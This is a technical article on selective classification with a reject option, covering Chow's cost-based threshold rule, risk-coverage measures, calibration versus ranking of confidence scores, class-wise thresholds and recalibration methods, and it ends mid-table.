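# Selective prediction and the reject option, and why language models' stated confidence does not supply the probability they need

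## What it means for a classifier to decline to answer

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a scanned character to one of the ten digits, or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers answer every time. A classifier with a reject option can also give no answer, and the study of when it should do so is called selective prediction or selective classification. In one of the earliest treatments, C. K. Chow (1957) framed character recognition by machines as a decision problem, with separate weights for an error, a rejection and a correct recognition.

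The US Postal Service runs a system of this kind. When a sorting machine cannot read an address, a clerk in Salt Lake City gets an image of it and types in what the machine missed. *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (USPS, 2024) reports that the machines can read about 99% of addresses, and that about 2.3 million images a day still reach the clerks. Holli Apodaca, a supervisor at the centre, says each clerk handles around 900 images an hour. At that rate, a day's images take more than 2,500 hours of typing, though each image takes only a few seconds. When a machine misreads an address instead of passing it to a clerk, the letter goes to the wrong place and somebody has to discover the error.

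An early neural network for reading zip codes had to refuse more than two characters for every error it avoided. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues tested it on 2,707 characters, most of them handwritten digits from real mail. When it answered every time, it got 3.4% wrong, or about 92 characters. They then let it refuse a character if its strongest output was too weak, its second strongest was too strong, or the two were too close together. Refusing 5.7% of the characters reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%. That is about 154 refusals to avoid about 66 errors, so the network would have classified nearly 90 of the refused characters correctly. On the handwritten digits alone, it had to refuse 9% to reach the same error rate. Both refusal rates are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the thresholds using the test set.

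Any answer a classifier gives may be wrong, but refusing to answer also has drawbacks, including the loss of answers that would have been right. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) points out that a classifier can always avoid errors by refusing everything, but nobody would want such a classifier.

### Scores, thresholds and refusals

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a classifier, a confidence score and a threshold. The confidence score can be any number meant to be higher when the classifier's answer is more likely to be right. The system abstains when this score is below the threshold, written τ.

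The confidence score may differ from the posterior, which is the probability of each possible class given the input. Suppose that of all the images that look exactly like a certain smudged digit, 60% are fours and 40% are nines. The posterior is then 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". The best answer is "4", which has a 0.6 chance of being right, and no reader can do better from the image alone. The confidence score is whatever number the system computes. Neural classifiers usually end in a softmax, a step that turns the raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, and a common choice of score is the largest of these. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but it takes measurement to find out whether they equal the posterior.

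*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons an answer can be unreliable, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity occurs where the classes overlap, as with the smudged digit, and where the type of classifier used cannot fit the true boundary between classes. Novelty means that the input is unlike anything in the training data. A Greek letter is novel to a digit classifier, but the classifier's softmax outputs will still sum to 1 over the ten digits.

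Here, a "stop rule" is a rule for deciding, in a single case, whether the system acts on its own answer or stops. The term does not refer to sequential stopping in statistical tests.

Rejecting and abstaining both mean giving no answer, while deferring means passing the case to another decision-maker, whose errors then count. The literature often doesn't distinguish rejection from deferral. For example, the lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe rejection as a refusal to put the input in any class, and add that a person or a second system may then look at the case. The postal machines defer to a clerk. If the clerk misreads one in twenty deferred images, then 100 deferred images add 5 errors, and a calculation that assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal will omit them unless the penalty already includes them.

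### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs at a given threshold:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases. Its best answer has a 0.98 chance of being right on 500 of them, 0.85 on another 300, and 0.60 on the remaining 200. If the system answers everything, the expected number of errors is 500 × 0.02 + 300 × 0.15 + 200 × 0.40 = 10 + 45 + 80 = 135. If its confidence score equals these chances, raising the threshold makes it decline the groups one at a time, starting with the 0.60 group.

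| Cases answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 135 | 13.5% |
| The 0.98 and 0.85 groups | 80% | 55 | 6.9% |
| The 0.98 group only | 50% | 10 | 2.0% |

Refusing to answer the weakest 200 cases avoids 80 errors but gives up 120 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal, which the table does not show.

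The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this curve on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that was right on 93.5% of the validation images. The error rate among answered images was 5.7% at 97.8% coverage, 2.6% at 89.7% coverage and 0.9% at 78.6% coverage. The later reduction in error required giving up more coverage per point. The first drop in coverage, about 8 points, lowered the error rate by 3.1 points, while the second, about 11 points, lowered it by 1.7.

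Researchers use the same procedure on newer systems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which deals with scientific reasoning, sweeps the threshold from 0 to 1, computes the area under the resulting curve, and reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use coverage and selective risk to evaluate a language model that either answers a factual question or writes "IDK". They note that selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, because the formula divides by zero.

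Selective risk leaves out the refused cases, which is a less obvious problem. It suits someone whose case the system has already answered, such as a patient deciding how far to trust a diagnosis. Traub and colleagues argue that it should not be averaged over thresholds to compare whole systems, because the average gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. They instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all cases, and call the result generalized risk. In the example, it is 13.5%, 5.5% and 1.0% for the three rows of the table. Both measures depend on accurate labels. Le Cun and colleagues traced about a quarter of their network's apparent errors to mislabeled test characters.

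### Calibration and ranking

The 1,000-case example assumed a score equal to the true chance of being right. Real scores fall short of that in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Ranking is how well a score places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's exact values. Six answers can illustrate how the usual measures reflect these two properties. Four have a score of 0.9, and three of those are right. The other two have a score of 0.6, and one of those is right.

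**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The 0.9 bin has an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The 0.6 bin has an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.10. So ECE = (4/6) × 0.15 + (2/6) × 0.10 = 0.133. Zero is perfect. (Six answers are far too few for a real estimate. A bin with two answers in it can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1.)

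**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The three right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the right answer contributes 0.16 and the wrong one 0.36. The sum is 1.36, and dividing by six gives 0.227. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

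**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. For example, four right answers and two wrong ones make eight pairs. If the right answer scores higher in three pairs, ties in four and scores lower in one, AUROC is (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.625. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

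Now keep the same six answers and change only the scores.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.227 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.6 becomes 0.5 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.625 |
| 0.667 for every answer | 0 | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 for each right answer, 0.2 for each wrong one | 0.533 | 0.340 | 1 |

The second row shows recalibration, which fits a map from raw scores to probabilities using labelled cases. The calibration becomes perfect only because the fit and the test use the same six answers, and the ranking does not change. In the third row, every answer gets the overall accuracy as its score, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to refuse. The scores in the last row separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are far from the error rates.

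The Brier column can be misleading about ranking. The constant score, which ranks nothing, does better than the original scores, which rank a little, and the perfect ranking does worst. Traub and colleagues object to using the Brier score in this setting because it mixes ranking with calibration. Terven and colleagues add that a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration. AUROC ignores how often the classifier is right, so a poor classifier with a good confidence score can have a higher AUROC than an excellent classifier with a mediocre one.

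We also cannot expect a perfect AUROC from accurate probabilities. In the 1,000-case example, a score that equals the true chance of a correct answer in every case has no calibration error in expectation, but its AUROC is only about 0.81. Ten of the answers scored 0.98 are wrong and 120 of those scored 0.60 are right, and nothing in the score distinguishes them from the other answers with the same value.

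### What the threshold needs

Where the threshold comes from determines which of these properties matters. Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a target error rate and search labelled cases for a threshold that meets it. They prefer this to working from costs, which can be hard to state, as when a self-driving car hands control back to the driver. They write that an ideal score for this purpose need only rank the answers coherently, and that its absolute values do not matter. The 0.3-and-0.2 score would therefore work with a threshold of 0.25.

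Chow's optimal rule compares the largest posterior with a threshold that the costs fix in advance. *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* states that the rule relies on exact knowledge of the posteriors. If the costs put the threshold at 0.8, a system that uses the 0.3-and-0.2 score refuses all six answers, including the four right ones.

Language models provide a score that the digit readers did not. When a user asks a model how sure it is of its answer, it will write a figure such as "90%". This stated confidence, often called verbalised confidence in the literature, looks like the number that Chow's rule requires, but earlier work that Terven and colleagues review found it was often too high. The model also may not act on the number, since it can write "40%" and give the answer anyway. What properties must a confidence number have for a threshold on it to be meaningful, and do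 language models produce such a number?

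## Chow's rule for rejecting a case

C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation when he wrote his 1957 paper on character recognition. He had in mind a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as checks. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and the machine samples the voltage at several points. Deteriorated print and circuit noise change the voltages a given character produces, so some signals fit two characters about equally well. Agrawala reprinted the paper and its 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

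Chow describes one earlier method of rejecting doubtful signals, which scores the signal against every character and rejects it if the second-best score is too close to the best. He wanted to find the best possible rule for a designer who knew the statistics of the noise. His 1957 paper derives the rule that minimizes expected loss, and proves that a rule of the same form makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then works out how the error rate changes as the system rejects more signals, and shows that the rejection rates alone determine it.

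### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of d, where d is between 0 and 1. Let x be the input and m(x) be the largest posterior probability of any answer given x.

If the system answers with class k, its expected cost is the probability that the true class is something else, 1 − P(k | x). The cheapest answer is therefore the most likely class, and it costs 1 − m(x) in expectation. Rejecting costs d whatever the true class is. So the system should reject when

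1 − m(x) > d, which is the same as m(x) < 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule, with the threshold τ = 1 − d. When the two sides are equal, answering and rejecting have the same expected loss, so either is fine. For the smudged digit with a 0.6 chance of being a four, answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.4. The system should reject it if the loss from rejecting is 0.2, and answer if that loss is 0.5.

The derivation applies to each case separately, so the threshold depends only on the costs. If next week's mail contains more smudged digits, the system will reject more digits, but the threshold will not change.

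With n classes, the largest posterior is at least 1/n, so a system has no reason to reject any case if its reject cost is 1 − 1/n or more. For two classes, that limit is 0.5, which is also the expected cost of answering by coin flip, since the answer is wrong half the time.

For each character, the machine in the 1957 paper multiplies how often the character occurs by how likely it is to produce the observed voltages. Dividing one character's product by the sum of all the products would give that character's posterior, so the machine can apply the rule by comparing the largest product with a fixed fraction of the sum. Chow admitted that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to obtain and that the optimum system may cost too much to build. He offered it as an ideal for practical circuits to imitate.

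The 1970 paper includes an example in which the input is a single number. Two equally common classes produce normally distributed values with the same standard deviation σ and with means μ₁ and μ₂, where μ₁ is the larger. The largest posterior is lowest at the midpoint between the means and rises on both sides, so the rule rejects a band around the midpoint. The band extends on each side by

σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂) × ln(1/d − 1).

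If the means are two standard deviations apart and d = 0.2, the band extends 0.69 standard deviations each way and contains 33% of the cases. A system that answers everything gets 15.9% wrong. Rejecting the cases in the band reduces errors to 4.5% of all cases and the average loss from 0.159 to 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.334 = 0.112. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the band is half as wide and contains only about 4% of the cases.

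### Other ways of stating the costs

Real costs seldom come as 0, d and 1. Let a right answer cost W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, with W_e the largest and W_c the smallest. Answering then costs m(x)W_c + (1 − m(x))W_e in expectation, and rejecting costs W_r. The system should reject when

m(x) < (W_e − W_r) / (W_e − W_c).

In the general case, d is one minus the right-hand side, or (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c). This is how much more a rejection costs than a right answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a right answer. Suppose a machine reading costs a post office 1 cent, a clerk's reading 7 cents and a misrouted letter 61 cents. Then d = 6/60 = 0.1, and the machine should send a clerk any address it has less than a 0.9 chance of reading correctly.

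Tests often use points instead of losses, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Negating the points gives losses of −1, 0 and λ. Adding 1 gives 0, 1 and 1 + λ, and dividing by 1 + λ gives 0, 1/(1 + λ) and 1. Neither step changes which option has the lower expected loss. So d = 1/(1 + λ) and τ = λ/(1 + λ), which matches the general formula.

| Reject cost d | Error penalty λ | Threshold τ |
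| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 |

A multiple-choice exam that deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer has λ = 0.25 and τ = 0.2. With five options, a blind guess has a 0.2 chance of being right, so guessing gains nothing on average. An exam with no deduction has τ = 0, so a candidate should never leave a question blank.

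Notation for the rule varies between papers. Chow writes t for the reject cost and rejects when the largest posterior is below 1 − t. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv credit Chow with the rule but write t for the threshold on the posterior itself, so their t = 0.9 is his t = 0.1. The meaning of λ also varies. In the table it is the error penalty, but in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) it is the cost of abstaining, which falls as the error penalty rises.

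All these versions assign the same loss to every error. The 1957 paper allows a different loss for each kind of mistake, and Chow's example is that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The system then needs more than the largest posterior, because it has to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer. It gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, or rejects the case if rejecting would have a lower loss. Suppose a character has a 0.85 chance of being a four and a 0.15 chance of being a nine, and rejecting it has a loss of 0.2. If every error has a loss of 1, answering "4" has an expected loss of 0.15, and the system should answer. If reading a nine as a four has a loss of 3, the expected loss of that answer rises to 0.45, and the system should reject. The loss from rejecting can also vary from case to case, as when the system defers to a person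 who finds some cases harder than others.

### Why no other rule does better

Chow's rule has the lowest expected loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss in every case. The 1957 paper also proves, without reference to losses, that no other rule makes fewer errors in expectation while rejecting the same share of cases.

The proof compares Chow's rule with any other rule that rejects the same share of cases. Whatever the other rule rejects, it makes the fewest expected errors by giving the most likely class on the remaining cases, so we can assume that it does. The two rules then differ only in which cases they reject. Because they reject the same share, every case that only the other rule answers is offset by a case that only Chow's rule answers. The first kind has an error probability of at least d and the second kind has one of at most d, so the other rule can't have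 fewer expected errors than Chow's rule.

In the 1,000-case example, the best answer has a 0.98 chance of being right on 500 cases, 0.85 on 300 and 0.60 on 200. At d = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so Chow's rule rejects the 200 cases at 0.60. Suppose another rule also rejects 200 cases, but answers ten of the 0.60 cases and rejects ten of the 0.85 cases instead. This adds 4 expected errors and removes 1.5. The other rule therefore makes 2.5 more errors on average than Chow's rule for the same number of rejections.

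A threshold alone can't reject exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases, because the 200 weakest are tied at the same posterior. The system has to choose 100 of those 200 at random, or by some other method that carries no information about which are right. Chow gives an example with two overlapping uniform distributions, where a fixed threshold rejects either all the ambiguous cases or none, and choosing among them at random gives the rejection rates in between.

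The theorem shows that Chow's rule is optimal among rules that use the same input and the true posteriors. A sharper scanner or a second photograph could allow better results than Chow's rule achieves on the original input, because it would change the posteriors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in estimated posteriors can make the rule suboptimal.

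The costs for the 1,000 cases show how the best amount of rejection depends on d.

| Cases rejected | Expected errors | Total cost at d = 0.2 | Total cost at d = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| The 0.60 group (200) | 55 | 55 + 40 = 95 | 55 + 20 = 75 |
| The 0.60 and 0.85 groups (500) | 10 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

At d = 0.2, the rule rejects 200 cases and the total loss is 95. Also rejecting the 300 cases in the 0.85 group would avoid 45 errors but add a rejection loss of 60. At d = 0.1, rejecting that group adds only 30, so the rule rejects it too and the total loss falls to 60. When d is 0.4 or higher, rejecting even the weakest group does not reduce the loss.

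### Calculating errors from rejections

Chow's 1970 paper showed that if the posteriors are true, one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. Chow called this main result somewhat unexpected.

Let R(s) be the share of cases whose error probability, 1 − m(x), exceeds s. This is also the share that the rule rejects when the reject cost is s. Let E(t) be the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly when the reject cost is t. Chow's relation is

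E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds − t R(t).

The relation holds because the integral of R(s) up to t is the average loss per case under Chow's rule, from errors and rejections together. A case with an error probability of 0.15 counts towards R(s) only when s is below 0.15. If t is 0.2, the case adds 0.15 to the integral, which is its expected loss when the system answers it. A case with an error probability of 0.40 counts for every s up to t, so it adds 0.2, which is the loss from rejecting it. Rejections account for tR(t) of the integral, so subtracting tR(t) leaves the part due to errors.

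In the 1,000-case example, the error probabilities are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.40. So R(s) is 1 for s below 0.02, then 0.5 up to 0.15, then 0.2 up to 0.40, and 0 from there on. For t = 0.2,

∫₀ᵗ R(s) ds = 0.02 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.095,

t R(t) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

E(t) = 0.095 − 0.04 = 0.055.

That is 55 errors in 1,000 cases, as before, and the integral gives the same total cost of 95. Extending the integral to t = 0.4, where rejections stop, gives 0.135, the error rate of a system that answers every case.

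Chow derived the relation differently, in a way that also explains why errors get harder to remove. Lowering t slightly makes the system reject a few more cases, all with an error probability of almost exactly t, so each new rejection removes t errors on average (dE/dR = −t). The system rejects the most doubtful cases first, which removes the most errors per rejection, and later rejections remove fewer. With two classes, even the first rejections remove at most half an error each on average, so the system rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

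Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 results have this shape, although their score was not a true posterior. Each extra refusal avoided about 0.40 errors as coverage fell from 97.8% to 89.7%, and about 0.15 as it fell from 89.7% to 78.6%.

Chow expected his relation between the error rate and the rejection rate to save work. Somebody usually has to look at a character to find out whether a machine has misread it, and a serious test needs many characters. Rejections are easy to count because the machine makes them. An engineer could run unlabelled documents through the machine, record the rejection rate at a range of thresholds, and calculate the error rate from the relation.

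The saving depends on the posteriors being correct. Suppose the machine computes 0.98 for the 500 easiest cases but is right on only 90% of them. Its rejection curve doesn't change, because the curve depends only on the posteriors the machine computes. At t = 0.2 the relation still gives 55 errors, but the machine makes 95, and only labelled cases can reveal the other 40. Chow recommended measuring the real error and reject rates, though this is laborious, and comparing them with the curve that the assumed probabilities imply. A gap between the two is a sign that the designer should revise the model.

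Every case that the system answers has an error probability of at most t, so the selective risk can't exceed t. It is usually well below t because it is an average over all the answered cases, many of which have a much lower error probability. In the example, a confidence threshold of 0.8 allows an error probability of up to 20% on any answered case, but the selective risk is 6.9%.

### Capping the risk or guaranteeing coverage

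To use Chow's rule, someone must decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out that this is difficult when the two are measured in different units, such as hours of a doctor's time and harm to a patient. They study two formulations that don't require the comparison. The bounded-improvement model maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk under a set limit, and the bounded-abstention model minimizes selective risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum.

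They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost-based model. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below a threshold, and rejects the case if the loss is above it. When the two are equal, the system may have to choose at random between answering and rejecting. When every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − m(x), and the strategy is Chow's rule with a different way of choosing the threshold. The threshold is the reject cost in the cost-based model, but in the other two it depends on the whole distribution of easy and hard cases.

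Suppose that a manager caps selective risk at 5% in the 1,000-case example. Answering only the 0.98 group gives a risk of 2.0%, and adding the whole 0.85 group raises it to 6.9%, which breaks the cap. The optimal strategy answers the 0.98 group and a random half of the 0.85 group. That makes 650 answers with 10 + 22.5 = 32.5 expected errors, which is exactly 5%. A manager who instead took "5% risk" to mean a threshold of 0.95 would answer only 500 cases, and lose 150 answers that the cap allows. If the manager asks for at least 90% coverage, the optimal strategy answers the first two groups and a random half of the 0.60 group, with a selective risk of 95/900, or 10.6%. (Franc and colleagues note that the randomizing is usually unnecessary when the inputs vary continuously, because almost no cases then fall exactly on the threshold.)

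So a target implies a reject cost, even if nobody states one. The 5% cap puts the cutoff at an error probability of 0.15, so the manager acts as if a rejection were 0.15 times as bad as an error. The 90% coverage requirement puts the cutoff at 0.40. Someone who would never have agreed to a reject cost of 0.40 may still find "answer at least 90% of cases" reasonable.

When the mix of cases changes, Chow's rule with a fixed d still treats each case the same way, but a system held to a fixed error rate or coverage may have to change which cases it answers. Suppose the 500 easiest cases go elsewhere and only the 0.85 and 0.60 groups remain. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule still answers the 0.85 group. Under the 5% cap, the system can't answer anything, since its safest remaining answers are wrong 15% of the time. A 90% coverage requirement forces it to answer at least 450 of the remaining 500 cases,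 including at least 150 from the 0.60 group.

The appendix to Chow's 1957 paper proves which rule makes the fewest errors at a fixed rejection rate, and fixing the coverage fixes that rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow with this result under a technical condition and, for two classes, extends it to arbitrary distributions by randomizing. Franc and colleagues therefore claim too much about the coverage requirement when they say that, before their work, the optimal strategies for it and for the cap were unknown outside special cases. They add a treatment of both targets for any number of classes and any way of penalizing errors, with the exact conditions that an optimal strategy must satisfy.

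Their results also cover an already trained classifier that doesn't always choose the best answer. The system should reject according to the expected loss of the answer the classifier gives. If the posterior is 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9" and the classifier outputs "9", the chance that its answer is right is 0.3, and using the largest posterior would overstate that chance.

Any of these strategies can work with just what Franc and colleagues call a proper uncertainty score, which is any number that ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss. The threshold then has to move to the matching point on the new scale. With a coverage requirement, counting is enough to find that point, since a system that must answer 90% of cases rejects the most uncertain 10%. With a cap on risk, finding it requires labelled cases, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. With a fixed reject cost, the ranking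 alone is not enough to find it, as the example with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 showed.

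## What a confidence score must satisfy for the rule to work

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the posteriors. A working classifier only estimates them, and designers usually substitute these estimates and leave the threshold at 1 − d. Whether this works depends on how often the classifier is right at each score.

Let a(s) be the fraction of answers with confidence score s that are correct. If the score is the only information a system has, a(s) replaces the largest posterior in Chow's rule, so the system should answer when a(s) is above 1 − d and reject when it is below. A single threshold on s implements this rule if a(s) crosses 1 − d only once, from below, and the threshold is set at that crossing.

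Calibration means that a(s) = s for every score. The crossing is then at 1 − d for every d, which is where Chow's rule puts the threshold. A badly calibrated score can still lead to the right decisions for some values of d. Suppose a score gives 0.9 to answers that are right 98% of the time and 0.3 to answers that are right 60% of the time. At d = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and the decisions are right because each score falls on the same side of the threshold as the actual accuracy. At d = 0.05 the threshold rises to 0.95, and the system wrongly rejects answers that have a 0.98 chance of being right.

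If accuracy always rises with the score, a(s) crosses 1 − d at most once, but the crossing could be anywhere on the scale. For a score that is an increasing function g of the posterior, it is at g(1 − d), as Dalitz notes in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (2009), and someone has to estimate that point from labelled cases. (A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises everywhere, because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.)

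### Two ways to reject nothing

In the 1,000-case example at d = 0.2, a system with access to the true chances of being correct (0.98, 0.85 and 0.60) rejects the 200 cases at 0.60, for a total loss of 95.

If the classifier instead gives the three groups scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92, the ranking is as good as before. But every score is above 0.8, so the system answers everything and makes 135 errors, for a total loss of 135. Applying Chow's relation between errors and rejections to these scores gives an expected 500 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.08 = 36 errors.

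Suppose the classifier gives every case a score of 0.865, its overall accuracy. This score is perfectly calibrated, and Chow's relation correctly predicts 135 errors, but the rule rejects no cases.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Cost with threshold 0.8 | Cost with the best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True chances | 0.81 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.099 | 135 | 95 |
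| 0.865 for every case | 0.5 | 0 | 135 | 135 |

Moving the threshold to anywhere between 0.92 and 0.95 corrects all the errors caused by the overconfident score. No threshold can do this for the constant score, because it doesn't distinguish between questions. Given only a score of 0.865, the right decision is to answer everything, since the expected loss of 0.135 is less than the 0.2 loss from abstaining.

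*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that AUROC is less useful than calibration in deployment, because a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps the same AUROC. This objection is fair if the threshold must stay at 1 − d, but the table suggests that AUROC is more useful for someone with enough labelled cases to move the threshold.

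### Cases that share a score

The constant score's flaw is harder to spot in less extreme cases. A calibrated score can assign the same value to inputs with quite different posterior probabilities of being right, because calibration only requires that value to match their average.

Suppose the 300 cases at 0.85 are 200 printed addresses, which the machine reads correctly 95% of the time, and 100 handwritten ones, which it reads correctly 65% of the time. That makes 190 + 65 = 255 right answers, or 85%, so the score is calibrated. At d = 0.2, the system answers all 300. A system whose score separated the two kinds would reject the handwritten addresses, which would avoid 35 errors for a rejection cost of 20. The total cost would fall from 95 to 80.

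Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this kind of loss as ranking error. This is the difference in accuracy, at the same coverage, between the cases a system answers and the cases it would answer if it ranked them by the true chance of being right. At 70% coverage, the best 700 cases in the example are the 0.98 group and the printed addresses, with an accuracy of 97.1%. The system with the shared score has to choose 200 of the 300 middle cases at random, and its accuracy is 94.3%. The ranking error is therefore 2.9 percentage points, even though the score has no calibration error.

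The people whose cases get misleading scores may have something in common. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the label. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube or other devices. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no device, and these patients may still need a diagnosis.

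The team trained ordinary classifiers, rejected the least confident cases, and tracked each group's accuracy. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how one sentence bears on another, and negation words are the misleading cue. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% there raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

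On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender. As the system rejected more, accuracy rose for the other groups but fell for the group with the worst accuracy. Within that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident, so the group's a(s) sloped downwards, although the average over everybody sloped upwards.

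Jones and colleagues also checked whether this just reflects the lower accuracy the worst groups start with. They built a reference system that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the cases without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, did help. It made the groups' accuracies similar at full coverage, and rejecting cases then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which isn't always available.

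### Separate thresholds for separate classes

If the score is off by a different amount for each class, a single threshold can be wrong for all of them. Suppose that answers of "4" with a score of 0.85 are right 75% of the time, and answers of "9" with a score of 0.75 are right 85% of the time. At d = 0.2 the system should reject the fours and accept the nines, but any threshold low enough to accept the nines also accepts the fours.

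Fumera, Roli and Giacinto give an example of this in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They take two classes with normally distributed values and assume that the estimated posteriors are accurate except where the classes overlap. There, the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. With these estimates, Chow's rule answers some cases it should reject on one side and rejects some it should answer on the other. No single threshold gives the correct reject region, but a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the underestimated class does.

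They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as the single threshold. This follows because setting all the class thresholds equal gives back the single threshold. The method's usefulness depends on how large the gain is and whether one can find the right values. Their algorithm starts with no rejections and, at each step, makes the threshold increase that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when it reaches a limit on the rejection rate, and it may miss the best combination of thresholds.

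Fumera and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each class on 10,944 pixels from satellite-style optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes including carrots, potatoes and bare soil. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate they compared, up to 20%, and a small neural network gave similar results. But they chose the thresholds on the test pixels. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in the test set better than one can, so some of the advantage may not carry over to new images.

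### Recalibrating a score

Another option is to leave the threshold at 1 − d and correct the score. The three common ways to correct it all start with labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training.

Temperature scaling divides the logits, the raw outputs that go into the softmax, by a single number T, the temperature, and then applies the softmax. The classifier's designer picks the T that gives the true labels the highest likelihood. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is equivalent. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart.

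Platt scaling takes a single raw score z, such as a two-class logit, and returns 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)). It fits a and b to the labelled cases by maximum likelihood. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case in which b = 0 and a = 1/T.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and computes the accuracy at each score. If a score has a higher accuracy than the next score up, it merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy. It repeats this until the accuracies no longer fall. If 8 of 10 answers at a score of 0.7 are right but only 7 of 10 at 0.8, all 20 answers get a new score of 0.75.

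Applying each method to the overconfident scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.92 shows how the methods differ. The calculation treats the 1,000 cases as a two-class problem and uses the expected number of right answers in each group, as if labelled data were unlimited.

| Method | New scores | ECE | Rejected at 0.8 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
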